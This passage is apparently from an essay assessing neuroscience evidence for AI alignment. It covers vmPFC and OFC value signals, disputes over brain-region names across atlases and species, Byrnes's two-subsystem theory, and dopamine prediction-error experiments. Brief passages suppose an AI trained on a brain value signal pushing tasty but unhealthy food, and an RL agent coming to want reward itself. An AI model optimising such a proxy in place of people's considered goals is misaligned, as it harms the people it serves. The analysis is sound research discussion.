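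Activity in these areas does contribute to some choices, and the monkey results are hard to explain if it is a mere by-product. But stimulation experiments cannot easily distinguish raising the value of an offer from strengthening the tendency to choose it. The rat and monkey experiments also differed in species, amount of practice and method, any of which could explain why only one kind of interference had an effect. The causal evidence supports a role for the OFC in choice, particularly in unfamiliar choices, but does not show whether the OFC uses a common scale to play that role.

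### Training or checking an AI on the signal

A relative signal would be hard to use as a score. If activity for option B is high when the alternative is C and low when it is A, the signal for an AI's plan also depends on what the person is comparing it with. Developers could still learn which of two plans the person preferred at that moment, but they could not add up scores from different occasions or compare scores between people, as they would need to do to balance the interests of many people.

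Even a perfect common scale might measure the wrong thing. The volunteers in the study by Scholz and colleagues were all dieting, yet in 65 of the 80, vmPFC activity followed how tasty they found the food and showed no detectable link to how healthy they thought it was. An AI trained to raise that signal in those 65 would offer them tasty food even when it was unhealthy. The signal seems to reflect what people are inclined to choose now, which may differ from what they would want an AI to help them achieve. The experiments also used snacks, juice and small sums of money, so they give little reason to think that the same activity would reflect a person's views on justice or the welfare of future generations.

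Value signals are also hard to validate independently, because researchers identify them by finding brain activity that matches people's choices. A scan that agrees with a choice adds no information beyond the choice itself, while a scan that disagrees might reflect either a hidden preference or noise. With a reliability near 0.4, noise is a serious possibility. To justify trusting the scan over the choice, developers would need a third standard, such as whether people later regretted what they had done, but they could then train the AI on reports of regret without using scans.

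If Hayden and Niv are right, the difficulty extends to methods that use no brain data, such as inverse reinforcement learning, the technique Sarma and Hay proposed. No fixed scale of value can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so an AI that assumes such a scale will misread some of that person's choices. But psychologists found these inconsistencies by watching people choose, so designers have reason to allow for them whether or not Hayden and Niv are right about neurons.

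Programmers can give an AI an explicit value for every action or train a policy without such values. Both kinds of system can learn to act well, so the answer for the brain doesn't dictate how to build an AI either.

Byrnes's argument is compatible with either outcome because it concerns reward, not the value of options. Hayden and Niv draw the same distinction: they deny that the brain routinely assigns a value to each option, but accept that reinforcement learning models presuppose a common currency for the rewards an animal receives. None of the experiments on the vmPFC or the OFC tested Byrnes's account of where reward comes from.

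## One name for several brain regions

When two papers report a value signal in the vmPFC, readers usually take each as support for the other. That is justified only if both papers use the name for the same tissue, and researchers have never agreed on the vmPFC's boundaries. Many other names in neuroscience have the same problem. It gets worse when someone applies a result from rats or mice to people, as alignment arguments often require.

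### The borders of the vmPFC

Anatomists divide the cortex into areas according to how its cells are packed and layered, and many still use the numbers that Korbinian Brodmann published in 1909. The vmPFC is not one of Brodmann's areas. According to the 2021 review *Prefrontal connectomics*, its name spread mainly through brain imaging. Different studies apply the name to different areas.

In *The Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Lopez-Persem, Verhagen and colleagues (2019) list areas 10, 14, 25 and 32 as those that have been called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). A 2020 paper, *Stability or Plasticity?*, includes 14 and 25, adds area 12 and part of 11, and assigns 10 and 32 to other regions. A 2018 experiment, *Neural mechanisms for learning self and other ownership*, used area 11 and part of 14 as the vmPFC and treated area 25 as part of another region, the subgenual cingulate.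 *Prefrontal connectomics* mentions researchers who include only areas 10 and 32, so their vmPFC shares no numbered area with the one in *Stability or Plasticity?*.

Some of this disagreement is about where the numbered areas lie. *The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and emotion regulation* (Alexander, Wood and Roberts, 2022) describes a site that falls in area 14 on one standard map of the human brain and in area 10 on another. Only one of the two maps extends area 25 onto the underside of the frontal lobe.

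The border between the vmPFC and the OFC is also unclear. According to *The role of the medial prefrontal cortex in cognition, ageing and dementia* (2021), some researchers use "orbitofrontal" as another name for the vmPFC. A September 2026 review, *Deep brain stimulation mechanisms in comorbid pain and emotional dysregulation*, includes only the medial part of the OFC in the vmPFC, along with the subgenual cingulate.

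These choices matter because the areas differ in function. Alexander and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that divided the vmPFC into three parts. One part at the front was linked to value, another at the front to thinking about people, and one at the back to emotion. Their laboratory also used drugs to over-activate area 25 in marmosets, a small monkey. The animals reacted more strongly to threats and would do less work for a reward. Over-activating the neighbouring area 32 did not reduce their anticipation of reward. Higher activity in "the vmPFC" might therefore come from tissue that tracks how much someone wants something, or from tissue that reduces wanting when over-activated by a drug. A developer who hoped to read people's values from the region would need to know which tissue was active.

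Researchers can partly avoid the naming problem by reporting coordinates, which give a point's distance in millimetres to the right, forward and up from a standard origin. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, list a vmPFC peak at (2, 28, −20) from one earlier study and a peak at (−8, 42, 0) from another. They are √(10² + 14² + 20²) = √696, or about 26 mm, apart, which is more than the width of the 20 mm cube that Poldrack used to stand for Broca's area. Two other peaks on the list, at (6, 44, −10) and (6, 46, −10), are only 2 mm apart. *Stability or Plasticity?* mentions an imaging study that set the upper border of the vmPFC at a height of −10. By that rule, the peak at (−8, 42, 0) is outside the vmPFC, and the two peaks at a height of −10 are exactly on its border.

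Coordinates are also imperfect, because people's brains fold differently. Lopez-Persem and colleagues examined 114 hemispheres from 57 people. Two grooves ran through the vmPFC in every hemisphere. A third, the inferior rostral sulcus, was present in 64 percent of hemispheres, and a fourth, the subgenual intralimbic sulcus, in 44 percent. These optional grooves shift the permanent ones. The permanent grooves' positions differed by about 4 mm on average, and by as much as 16 mm vertically, between hemispheres with only the inferior rostral sulcus and those with only the subgenual one.

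The location of brain activity varied with each person's folds. The vmPFC belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together when people rest or let their minds wander. In the vmPFC, this activity was strongest along the front half of one of the permanent grooves. Lopez-Persem and colleagues detected the network better when they marked out that groove in each person than when they used a disc at fixed coordinates. Most imaging studies average over people without correcting for these differences in folding.

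### How far brain atlases agree

An atlas divides the brain into named regions. Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, applied eight atlases to the left half of one person's brain, so differences between people could not affect the result. On average, a region in one atlas overlapped about five regions in another. One atlas's "superior temporal" region contained 71 percent of another's "superior temporal gyrus", but only 33 percent of that region's volume lay inside the gyrus, and 36 percent lay inside the second atlas's "middle temporal gyrus".

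Bohland and colleagues also divided the same brain at random, into the same numbers of regions as the atlases, to see how much agreement chance would produce. By a standard index, many pairs of real atlases agreed no better than random ones. But that index gives a lower score when one atlas splits another's region into smaller pieces, which is hardly a disagreement. By an index that allows for splitting, most pairs did better than chance, though several involving versions of the older Talairach atlas did not. One of those versions labelled only about a quarter of the grey matter, which explains much of its low score.

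The atlases agreed best on large structures deep in the brain, such as the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. However, *Toward a Common Terminology for the Thalamus* (2019) found that the divisions of the thalamus rarely match one to one across atlases. Agreement on a structure's outline is therefore little help in finding a small group of cells inside it.

Many imaging researchers now report networks, which are groups of areas whose activity rises and falls together, but the names of networks are no more consistent. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* (Kong, Spreng and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked scientists to name networks from pictures. Agreement was 97 percent for the network that handles movement and touch, 92 percent for the visual network and 93 percent for the default network. The scientists did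 not reach a consensus on any other network.

Kong and colleagues then compared 230 networks from 16 atlases. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. Two networks of 1,000 voxels each that share 300 voxels have a coefficient of 600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3. The networks that four atlases named "salience" were in largely different places.

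Their software calculates this overlap between a new result and the networks in many atlases, and rotates the maps at random to find how much overlap would occur by chance. When 997 people did a memory task, their activity matched networks with similar names in several atlases. When they did a task about what others were thinking, it matched networks called "language" and "context" in one atlas and "ventral attention" in another. Kong and colleagues advise great caution in naming such a result. Alignment researchers who cite studies of social understanding are therefore relying on research in which the labels are especially poor. An earlier report from the same expert group, *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (2023), advises against labelling a pattern of activity only with a psychological term the researcher has chosen.

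Using one name for several brain regions can greatly weaken evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result has a probability of 0.8 if a claim about a region is true and 0.08 if it is false, a ratio of 10. Suppose also that the study has only a one in three chance of having examined that region, and that elsewhere the result has a probability of 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. The overall probabilities are then 0.47 and 0.23, and the ratio falls to about 2. An argument that relies on several papers can be weakened in this way by each of them. Agreeing on borders would help, although the 70 teams in the gambling study still disagreed after the organisers applied a common definition of each region.

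### From rodents to people

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether rodents have a prefrontal cortex. Brodmann identified the region in primates by a layer of small, densely packed cells, which rodents lack in their frontal cortex. Jerzy Rose and Clinton Woolsey later proposed defining it by its connections with the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, and rodents have cortex with those connections. The 2015 review *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* described it as generally accepted that rodents have a prefrontal cortex that partly corresponds to ours. But *The roles of rat medial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortices in relapse* (2022) points out that neighbouring motor areas share the connections that Rose and Woolsey used, so their criterion does not mark a clear border.

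In *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?*, Laubach, Amarante and colleagues (2018) object that researchers use "prefrontal cortex" to mean different things. They do not deny that rodents have one. Researchers who study people mostly use the term for the dorsolateral areas, which rodents do not have. Those who study rodents use it for areas on the inner surface of each hemisphere, which primate researchers often call anterior cingulate.

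This confusion has misdirected research. In monkeys, some dorsolateral neurons keep firing while the animal remembers a location. Several laboratories looked for such neurons in the "prefrontal cortex" of rats but found few or none. Where neurons did keep firing, their activity accompanied behavior such as holding down a lever or keeping still.

Laubach and colleagues also surveyed 38 researchers who had published on the prefrontal cortex. Of the 36 who said which areas make up the rodent vmPFC, 33 included the infralimbic cortex, and 16 included the prelimbic cortex just above it. Six put the prelimbic cortex in both the ventral and dorsal divisions. Only 8 of the 32 who worked with rodents counted the prelimbic cortex as part of the anterior cingulate, although anatomists do. The sample was small and self-selected, but it consisted of specialists.

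They proposed matching the names as follows.

| Primate name | Brodmann area | Common rodent names |
|---|---|---|
| Midcingulate cortex | 24 | Anterior cingulate, Cg1, Cg2 |
| Pregenual anterior cingulate | 32 | Prelimbic cortex, Cg3 |
| Subgenual anterior cingulate | 25 | Infralimbic cortex |

According to this table, the tissue that rodent researchers call anterior cingulate corresponds to the primate midcingulate cortex, which is further back. *Aggression in BALB/cJ mice* describes a more complicated correspondence. Anatomists divide the human cingulate from front to back, into anterior and midcingulate cortex, but the usual mouse names divide the mouse cingulate from top to bottom, into Cg1 and Cg2. Cg1 and Cg2 each contain some tissue corresponding to both human regions. The mouse "anterior cingulate" also excludes areas 25 and 32, which are part of the human anterior cingulate.

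This affects the section on empathy, which compares recordings from the rat's anterior cingulate with scans of the human anterior cingulate. The shared name does not establish that the two sites correspond. Even with better names, it is unclear whether the anterior and mid-cingulate cortices have different functions in rodents, according to Francis-Oliveira, Leitzel and Niwa (2022) in *Are the Anterior and Mid-Cingulate Cortices Distinct in Rodents?*

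### A fear experiment that did not carry over

Research on fear shows how a shared name can mislead. If a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, and then hears the tone many times without one, its fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. When researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex before extinction, rats were worse at it and remembered it less well the next day. In similar experiments, brain scans of people showed activity in the vmPFC when they recalled that the signal was now safe. Because rodent researchers also call the infralimbic cortex the vmPFC, the human result seemed to confirm the rat result.

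Alexander and colleagues checked the locations. The infralimbic cortex corresponds to area 25, but the human activity was well in front of it, at a site called area 14 on one map and area 10 on another.

Their laboratory then silenced area 25 in marmosets, whose frontal lobes are organised more like ours. If area 25 worked like the rat's infralimbic cortex, silencing it should have made extinction harder. Instead, the animals showed less fear and extinction was faster. Neither silencing nor activating area 14 changed their learned fear. Someone who relied on the names and copied area 25 into an AI as a circuit for calming fear would be copying a region that seems to sustain fear in monkeys.

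The correspondence between the species partly holds. Over-activating the infralimbic cortex in rats or area 25 in marmosets reduces the response to reward. A 2021 mouse study also suggests that one pathway out of the infralimbic cortex can promote fear, so the contrast may depend partly on the pathway. Alexander and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare species one function at a time. Not all researchers follow this advice. The September 2026 review of deep brain stimulation still calls the infralimbic cortex the main functional counterpart of the whole human vmPFC.

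### Byrnes's subsystems on the map

Byrnes defines his two subsystems by what they do. The learning subsystem is whatever starts without useful content, so it learns from scratch by definition. His testable claim is that particular structures belong to it. He assigns them in the second post of his series, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026):

- To the learning subsystem: the whole cortex, including the hippocampus; the cerebellum; and an "extended striatum" that includes the nucleus accumbens and lateral septum. He counts one part of the amygdala with the cortex and another with the striatum.
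- To the steering subsystem: the hypothalamus, the brainstem, the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum.

The first version of his post assigned the entire telencephalon, which includes the cortex, striatum and pallidum, to the learning subsystem. In July 2024 he removed the pallidum because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He also notes a dispute about where the extended amygdala belongs, says the thalamus does not fit completely in the learning subsystem, and expects minor exceptions elsewhere. The largest dispute is over whether the cortex belongs in the learning subsystem.

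Byrnes's warning about AI would still hold after any of these changes, because programmers can build a learning system and a reward function without knowing where either is in the brain. His reason for separating the two functions also does not depend on anatomy. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that genes cannot attach an innate reaction to a learned concept, because they cannot specify which neurons will come to represent it, so innate reactions need their own sensory circuits. He finds the same arrangement in fruit flies, where smells reach both the mushroom body, which he thinks learns from scratch, and the lateral horn, which he treats as part of the steering subsystem. Flies have no cortex, so even on his account the division does not depend on the structures he names in people.

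Copying human social instincts, by contrast, requires researchers to know which brain regions produce them. If an innate circuit in the amygdala contributes to affection, a project that copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss it. Byrnes could redraw the border to include that circuit, but the AI would still lack that part of affection. The project also needs rodent findings to apply to the matching cells in people, and the fear experiments show that they can fail to apply even when the anatomical match is good.

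Redrawing borders also makes the theory harder to test. Correcting a mistake about the pallidum was reasonable, but if Byrnes reassigned every innate circuit found in the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem, no such discovery could count against the division. He would need to set the borders by some independent property before looking at what the tissue does.

### Cell types and connections instead of names

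Neuroscientists can reply that they no longer need to rely on names, because they can identify tissue by its cell types, connections and active genes, and look for the same combination in another species. Byrnes already does some of this. He groups the parts of the extended striatum by their common origin in the embryo, and thinks one cell type, the medium spiny neuron, occurs in all of them.

The approach has made progress in the cingulate cortex. *A new map of the rat isocortex and proisocortex* (2023) used the density of a chemical receptor to draw a clear border between the front and rear parts of Cg2, a border the usual rodent names don't mark. *Comparing mouse and human cingulate cortex organization using functional connectivity* (2024) compared which areas are active together in each species. In both, the front of the cingulate was linked mostly to the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens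 and the OFC, and the middle to areas for planning movement. This fits the similar front-to-back organisation that van Heukelum and colleagues described in 2020, though the human areas differed more from one another than the mouse areas did. In March 2026, *Whole-brain efferent projections of glutamatergic neurons in the cingulate cortex of mice* traced the outputs of the mouse cingulate using divisions that match the human ones.

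Atlases of cell types now cover whole brains. In 2023 Yao and colleagues sorted about four million mouse brain cells into roughly 5,300 types by the genes active in them. Siletti and colleagues did the same for more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the human brain and found 461 broad groups. The human samples came from dissected tissue, so the location of each type is known less precisely. In July 2026, *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* introduced a common atlas for mice, marmosets, macaques and humans. It scores how directly each species' own name for a region matches the shared name, from 3 for the same or an equivalent term to 1 for a region that only has a similar function. The front of the insula scores 3 in macaques and humans but 2 in mice and marmosets.

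However, regions with similar tissue can still differ in function. Anatomists matched the infralimbic cortex with area 25 because of its cell structure, and many of its connections are similar too, yet silencing the two regions had opposite effects on fear. A closer comparison of their connections would at least have suggested that they might differ. The rat's infralimbic cortex sends many fibres to inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which may be how it suppresses fear, while area 25 in macaques connects mainly to other parts of the amygdala. Researchers still had to silence area 25 to find out what it did.

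Cell atlases also do little to clarify existing evidence about human compassion and values, because an ordinary fMRI scan cannot show cell types. To use an atlas, researchers must still estimate which area a volunteer's activity came from, based on the brain's folds and coordinates.

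## Dopamine as a learning signal

Byrnes's argument begins with the claim that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning. The most commonly cited evidence for this comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of these neurons lie in two neighbouring midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres reach the striatum and the frontal cortex. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that the firing of these neurons closely matched a quantity that computer scientists were already using to train machines.

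### Temporal-difference learning

That quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted. It comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, inspired by data on how animals learn. The agent stores a value for every state, meaning every situation it can be in. When it moves from a state s to the next state s′, it calculates:

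δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- δ (delta) is the prediction error.
- r is the reward the agent receives during the move.
- V(s) is the value of the old state, which is the total future reward the agent expected from there, with later rewards counting for less.
- V(s′) is the value of the new state.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward loses for each step of delay.

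The agent then adds a fraction of δ to V(s). If things went better than predicted, it predicts more next time.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. The discount factor is 0.9, and the states before the light and after the juice have a value of 0. At first the light also has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the agent adds half of each error to the light's value, that value rises to 0.5 after the first trial and 0.75 after the second, and eventually gets very close to 1. By then the juice produces no error, but the light does, because it is the first sign that juice is coming. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is negative.

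### The recordings

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this formula with recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on.

| Event | δ in the example | Firing of dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice, before training | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst after the juice |
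| Light, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst after the light |
| Predicted juice, after training | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Omitted juice, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | Drop below the normal rate |

The drop in firing came when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light, although nothing else happened then. When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded neurons showed these responses.

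The example treats the whole wait as one step, so it can't explain this precise timing. Schultz and colleagues therefore divided the wait into many short states, each with its own value. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks a stimulus over time. Critics later focused on the assumption that the brain divides the wait this way.

The basic finding is reliable because other laboratories have repeated it in several species, with different tasks and recording methods. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls it probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The human evidence is less direct. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) reports fMRI scans of 39 people as they learned which pictures and actions led to money.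 Activity in the substantia nigra and the striatum correlated with the prediction errors of a temporal-difference model. But fMRI does not measure dopamine, and even these unusually detailed scans could not separate the groups of dopamine neurons within the substantia nigra.

### Switching the neurons on

Recordings cannot show that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar water, and a light then accompanies the sound, the rat learns little about the light. According to the formula, the sound already has a value of 1, so the sugar produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value.

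Steinberg and colleagues spent about two weeks teaching rats that they could get sugar water from a port during a sound. For the next four days, they added a flashing light to the sound and used optogenetics to switch on the dopamine neurons of one group of rats for one second each time sugar arrived. If dopamine signals a prediction error, this should make a fully predicted reward work like a surprising one.

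The next day, Steinberg and colleagues presented the flashing light alone, without sugar. On the first trial, the stimulated rats spent more time at the port than two control groups did. One group had received the same laser pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein. The other had received equivalent stimulation between trials, so the effect depended on when the neurons fired. The effect was not large, and when they averaged all three test trials, the difference between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

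A second experiment tested the negative error. Rats that had learned to expect sugar received water or nothing, which normally makes them lose interest. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sugar was due kept returning to the port more than controls did. After the sessions with no reward, they still returned more often a day later, without further stimulation.

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar more attractive. They gave rats grape and tropical punch flavours and stimulated the neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the stimulation seems to have changed what they learned about the cue without making the drink more attractive.

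These experiments show that a well-timed burst of dopamine activity is enough to produce learning, but not what the rats learned. In classical temporal-difference learning, a cue acquires a value but no information about what it predicts. Researchers call this "model-free" because the agent has no model of what leads to what. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that stimulated dopamine neurons in rats. The cues became associated with whatever came next, even when that was another cue with no value, and did not acquire value of their own.

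Steinberg's rats may therefore have learned "this light goes with sugar" rather than "this light is good". Either lesson would send a hungry rat to the port. An experimenter could test which one the rats had learned by making the sugar unappealing after training. A rat that had learned the association should lose interest in the light at once, while a rat that had only stored a value for the light would need new experience to change that value.

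### Many predictions at once

Classical temporal-difference learning stores one value per state, the average reward to expect. From 2017, AI researchers had success with distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns many predictions that together describe the whole range of possible rewards. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, asked whether the brain does the same. They report that the distributional method can at least double the performance of deep learning systems.

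The method requires only a small change to the learning rule, which is to let predictors weight positive and negative errors differently. Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. A predictor that gives both kinds of error the same weight settles at 5 drops, where they cancel out. A predictor that gives positive errors three times the weight settles at 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5. One that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the "optimistic" predictor at 7.5 has a negative error and the "pessimistic" one at 2.5 has a positive error.

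Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random. When the mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it. These differences were stable. The amount at which a neuron switched from a negative to a positive response in half of the data predicted the amount in the other half. Neurons that gave more weight to positive errors also switched at larger amounts, as the theory requires.

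A second task used smells that signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50 percent smell and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance alone would produce about 3 such neurons in total. A later study, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found the same kind of diversity in single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex.

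This is better evidence for a link between brains and AI than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the theory came from engineering and predicted a specific pattern that the standard account did not. However, Dabney and colleagues tested the theory on existing recordings, many of them from only a few mice.

### Looking backward from the reward

In temporal-difference learning, an animal predicts how much reward will follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that when something important happens, the animal instead searches its memory for what came before and checks whether the earlier event precedes rewards more often than chance. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Rewards are such events from the start, and a cue becomes one when the animal learns that it leads to reward.

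The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a light comes on 10 times and a drop of juice follows each time, but the animal also receives 40 drops without any light. The forward probability, that juice follows the light, is 100 percent, while the backward probability, that the light preceded a given drop, is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. An animal that knows how often each event occurs can convert one probability into the other with Bayes' theorem: 0.2 × 50 ÷ 10 = 1.

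In simulations, this account reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking and the responses to rewards of different sizes, so those results do little to favour prediction error over it. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results. They measured dopamine release in mice, in the part of the nucleus accumbens where the evidence for prediction error was strongest. The table gives six of the tests.

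| Experiment | Expected if dopamine signals prediction error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice that have never had sugar water get drops at random moments | Response to sugar starts high and falls slightly | Response rose in every mouse |
| Same experiment, comparing short and long waits between drops | Larger response after a short wait | Larger response after a long wait |
| Delay between a sound and sugar increases from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the sound shrinks | No significant change |
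| Sugar stops following the sound | Response to the sound disappears as the mice stop licking | Response continued well after they stopped licking |
| A second cue comes while the mouse waits for the sugar that the first cue predicted | Dopamine falls at the second cue | Dopamine rose, but less than usual |
| Two cues precede sugar, and the researchers suppress dopamine from the second cue until the sugar | Mice do not learn | Every mouse learned |

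All six results agree with the backward-looking account. The first result is especially hard to explain as prediction error, because the first reward should surprise the mice at least as much as any later one. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so a slow discovery that sugar is pleasant cannot explain the result either.

Jeong and colleagues also tested how learning spreads through the wait between cue and reward. If the brain divides the wait into short states, each state should learn from the one after it, so the dopamine burst should move gradually backward from the reward to the cue. They saw the response to the cue grow, but they did not see a burst move backward. Another group had reported such a shift earlier that year.

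These tests are limited because the predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on how the researcher divides the animal's experience into states, and nobody can observe that division. Jeong and colleagues say they cannot rule out every possible division, so they conclude only that the theory fails with the conventional ones. They reasonably count this flexibility as a fault in the theory.

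### The replies

Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the prediction-error account with an experiment, reported in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then gave extra rewards, which came without warning for some mice and after a different cue for others. The original cue then preceded a smaller share of rewards in both groups, so Jeong's backward-looking account predicts a weaker response to it in both. But licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell only when the extra rewards came without warning.

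Qian and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning could explain this if waiting between trials also counts as a state with a value. When rewards arrive without warning, waiting becomes more valuable. If its value rises from 0 to 0.4 in the earlier example, the error at the light falls from 0.9 to 0.5, because the light is now a smaller improvement on waiting.

Supporters of the backward-looking account were not persuaded. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls the interpretation premature, because mice may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly the same. If so, some familiar cue still precedes every cued reward, which would preserve the association with the original cue. Each side has explained the other's best result by adding an assumption about how mice represent their surroundings. An experiment would be more decisive if both sides committed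 to those assumptions beforehand.

The supporters also have a newer result that doesn't depend on what happens in a single trial. According to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets 10 rewards in an hour and another gets 60, the first mouse learns six times as much from each reward, and both learn the same amount in total. Most models based on prediction error update once per trial, which implies that the second mouse should learn more.

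### Dopamine signals without value

Other recent findings suggest that dopamine signals more than errors in predicting reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats as they learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to reward. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward.

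Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that trains actions without reference to their value. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In the tail (rear part) of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Dopamine there did not respond to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected.

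The signal behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse has a 0.5 chance of going left when it hears a low tone, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which strengthens the habit. Once the chance is 0.9, the same movement gives an error of only 0.1. Consistent with this, the dopamine response shrank with practice and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar tone with white noise.

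When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a port, the mice gradually became more likely to make the same choice in response to the same kind of sound. But the mice showed no preference for a place where they had received this stimulation, so it seems to have strengthened a habit without feeling good or bad to them.

A system that only repeats its past actions cannot discover which ones are correct, and in a simulation it never learned the task. But repetition sped up learning when it was combined with an ordinary reward prediction error. Reward first made the correct action more common, and repetition then made it a habit. The mice seem to have learned in a similar way. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training but a growing effect as the mice became expert.

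Even dopamine signals about reward may use only part of what an animal knows. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* describes dopamine signals in another part of the striatum that compare the outcome with a prediction based only on the visible or audible stimulus, leaving out what the animal expects when there is no stimulus.

In their May 2026 review, Dudhabhate and Costa describe an open dispute over the classical theory of dopamine. Dopamine signals mostly match the theory in tasks simple enough for it to solve, and the match is best in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Researchers have accounted for several exceptions by modifying the theory, for instance by letting different neurons predict different features of a reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think other findings, such as dopamine's role in learning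 without any reward, require a different framework. They expect the field to improve the classical theory substantially or abandon it. Costa has a stake in the dispute, having led the 2025 study of neutral cues, but that study supports keeping prediction errors and extending them beyond reward.

### What follows about reward in AI

Alignment arguments can easily run together three claims that need different evidence:

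1. The brain has a teaching signal that resembles the one in reinforcement learning.
2. This signal shows what the brain's reward function rewards.
3. An agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward itself.

Experiments give good support to the claim that dopamine acts as a teaching signal. Stimulating dopamine neurons changes later behaviour, the effect depends on the timing, and the signal resembles a prediction error in many simple tasks. If Jeong and colleagues are right, dopamine still guides learning about rewards, but by a different algorithm from the one in textbooks. An argument that needs only "the brain learns from something like reward" would still hold in that case, but one that relies on the details of temporal-difference learning, such as how credit passes backward from one moment to the next, might not.

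Byrnes claims more specifically that the brain's reinforcement learning is model-based. The classic recordings fit a model-free algorithm equally well, so they give this claim little support. The experiments of Sharpe and Costa support it better because they link dopamine to learning which events follow which. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite evidence that the dopamine response to a particular reward falls as soon as that reward loses its appeal, which is easier to explain if the animal knows what the cue predicts. However, Colas and colleagues found that a model-free algorithm generally explained people's choices in their task better, after a penalty for complexity. The brain may well use both model-based and model-free learning.

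The recordings are much weaker evidence about what the brain rewards. The formula takes the reward, r, as an input, and Schultz and colleagues assumed that information about reward reaches the dopamine neurons from elsewhere in the brain. Their model works the same way whatever counts as reward. Suppose one animal has an innate drive for juice and another for company, and a light predicts each animal's reward. Both will show the errors from the table: 1 for the unexpected reward, 0 for the predicted one and −1 for the omitted one. The likelihood ratio between the two drives is 1, so observing this pattern doesn't help us tell which drive an animal has. Schultz and colleagues also noted that in machines, the designer's goals determine what counts as reward.

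Researchers can learn something about r by giving an animal different things and measuring the response, but the results are hard to interpret. The monkeys' neurons responded to a morsel of apple and to juice in much the same way. Some also responded to new objects that came with no reward, at least the first few times they were presented. After training, a neuron that fires at a light looks just like one that fires at food, so an observer who did not know the animal's history could mistake a learned cue for an innate reward. Similarly, human generosity may be rewarding only because it has brought approval. To find out which rewards are innate, researchers have to study the circuits that supply r, which Byrnes places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

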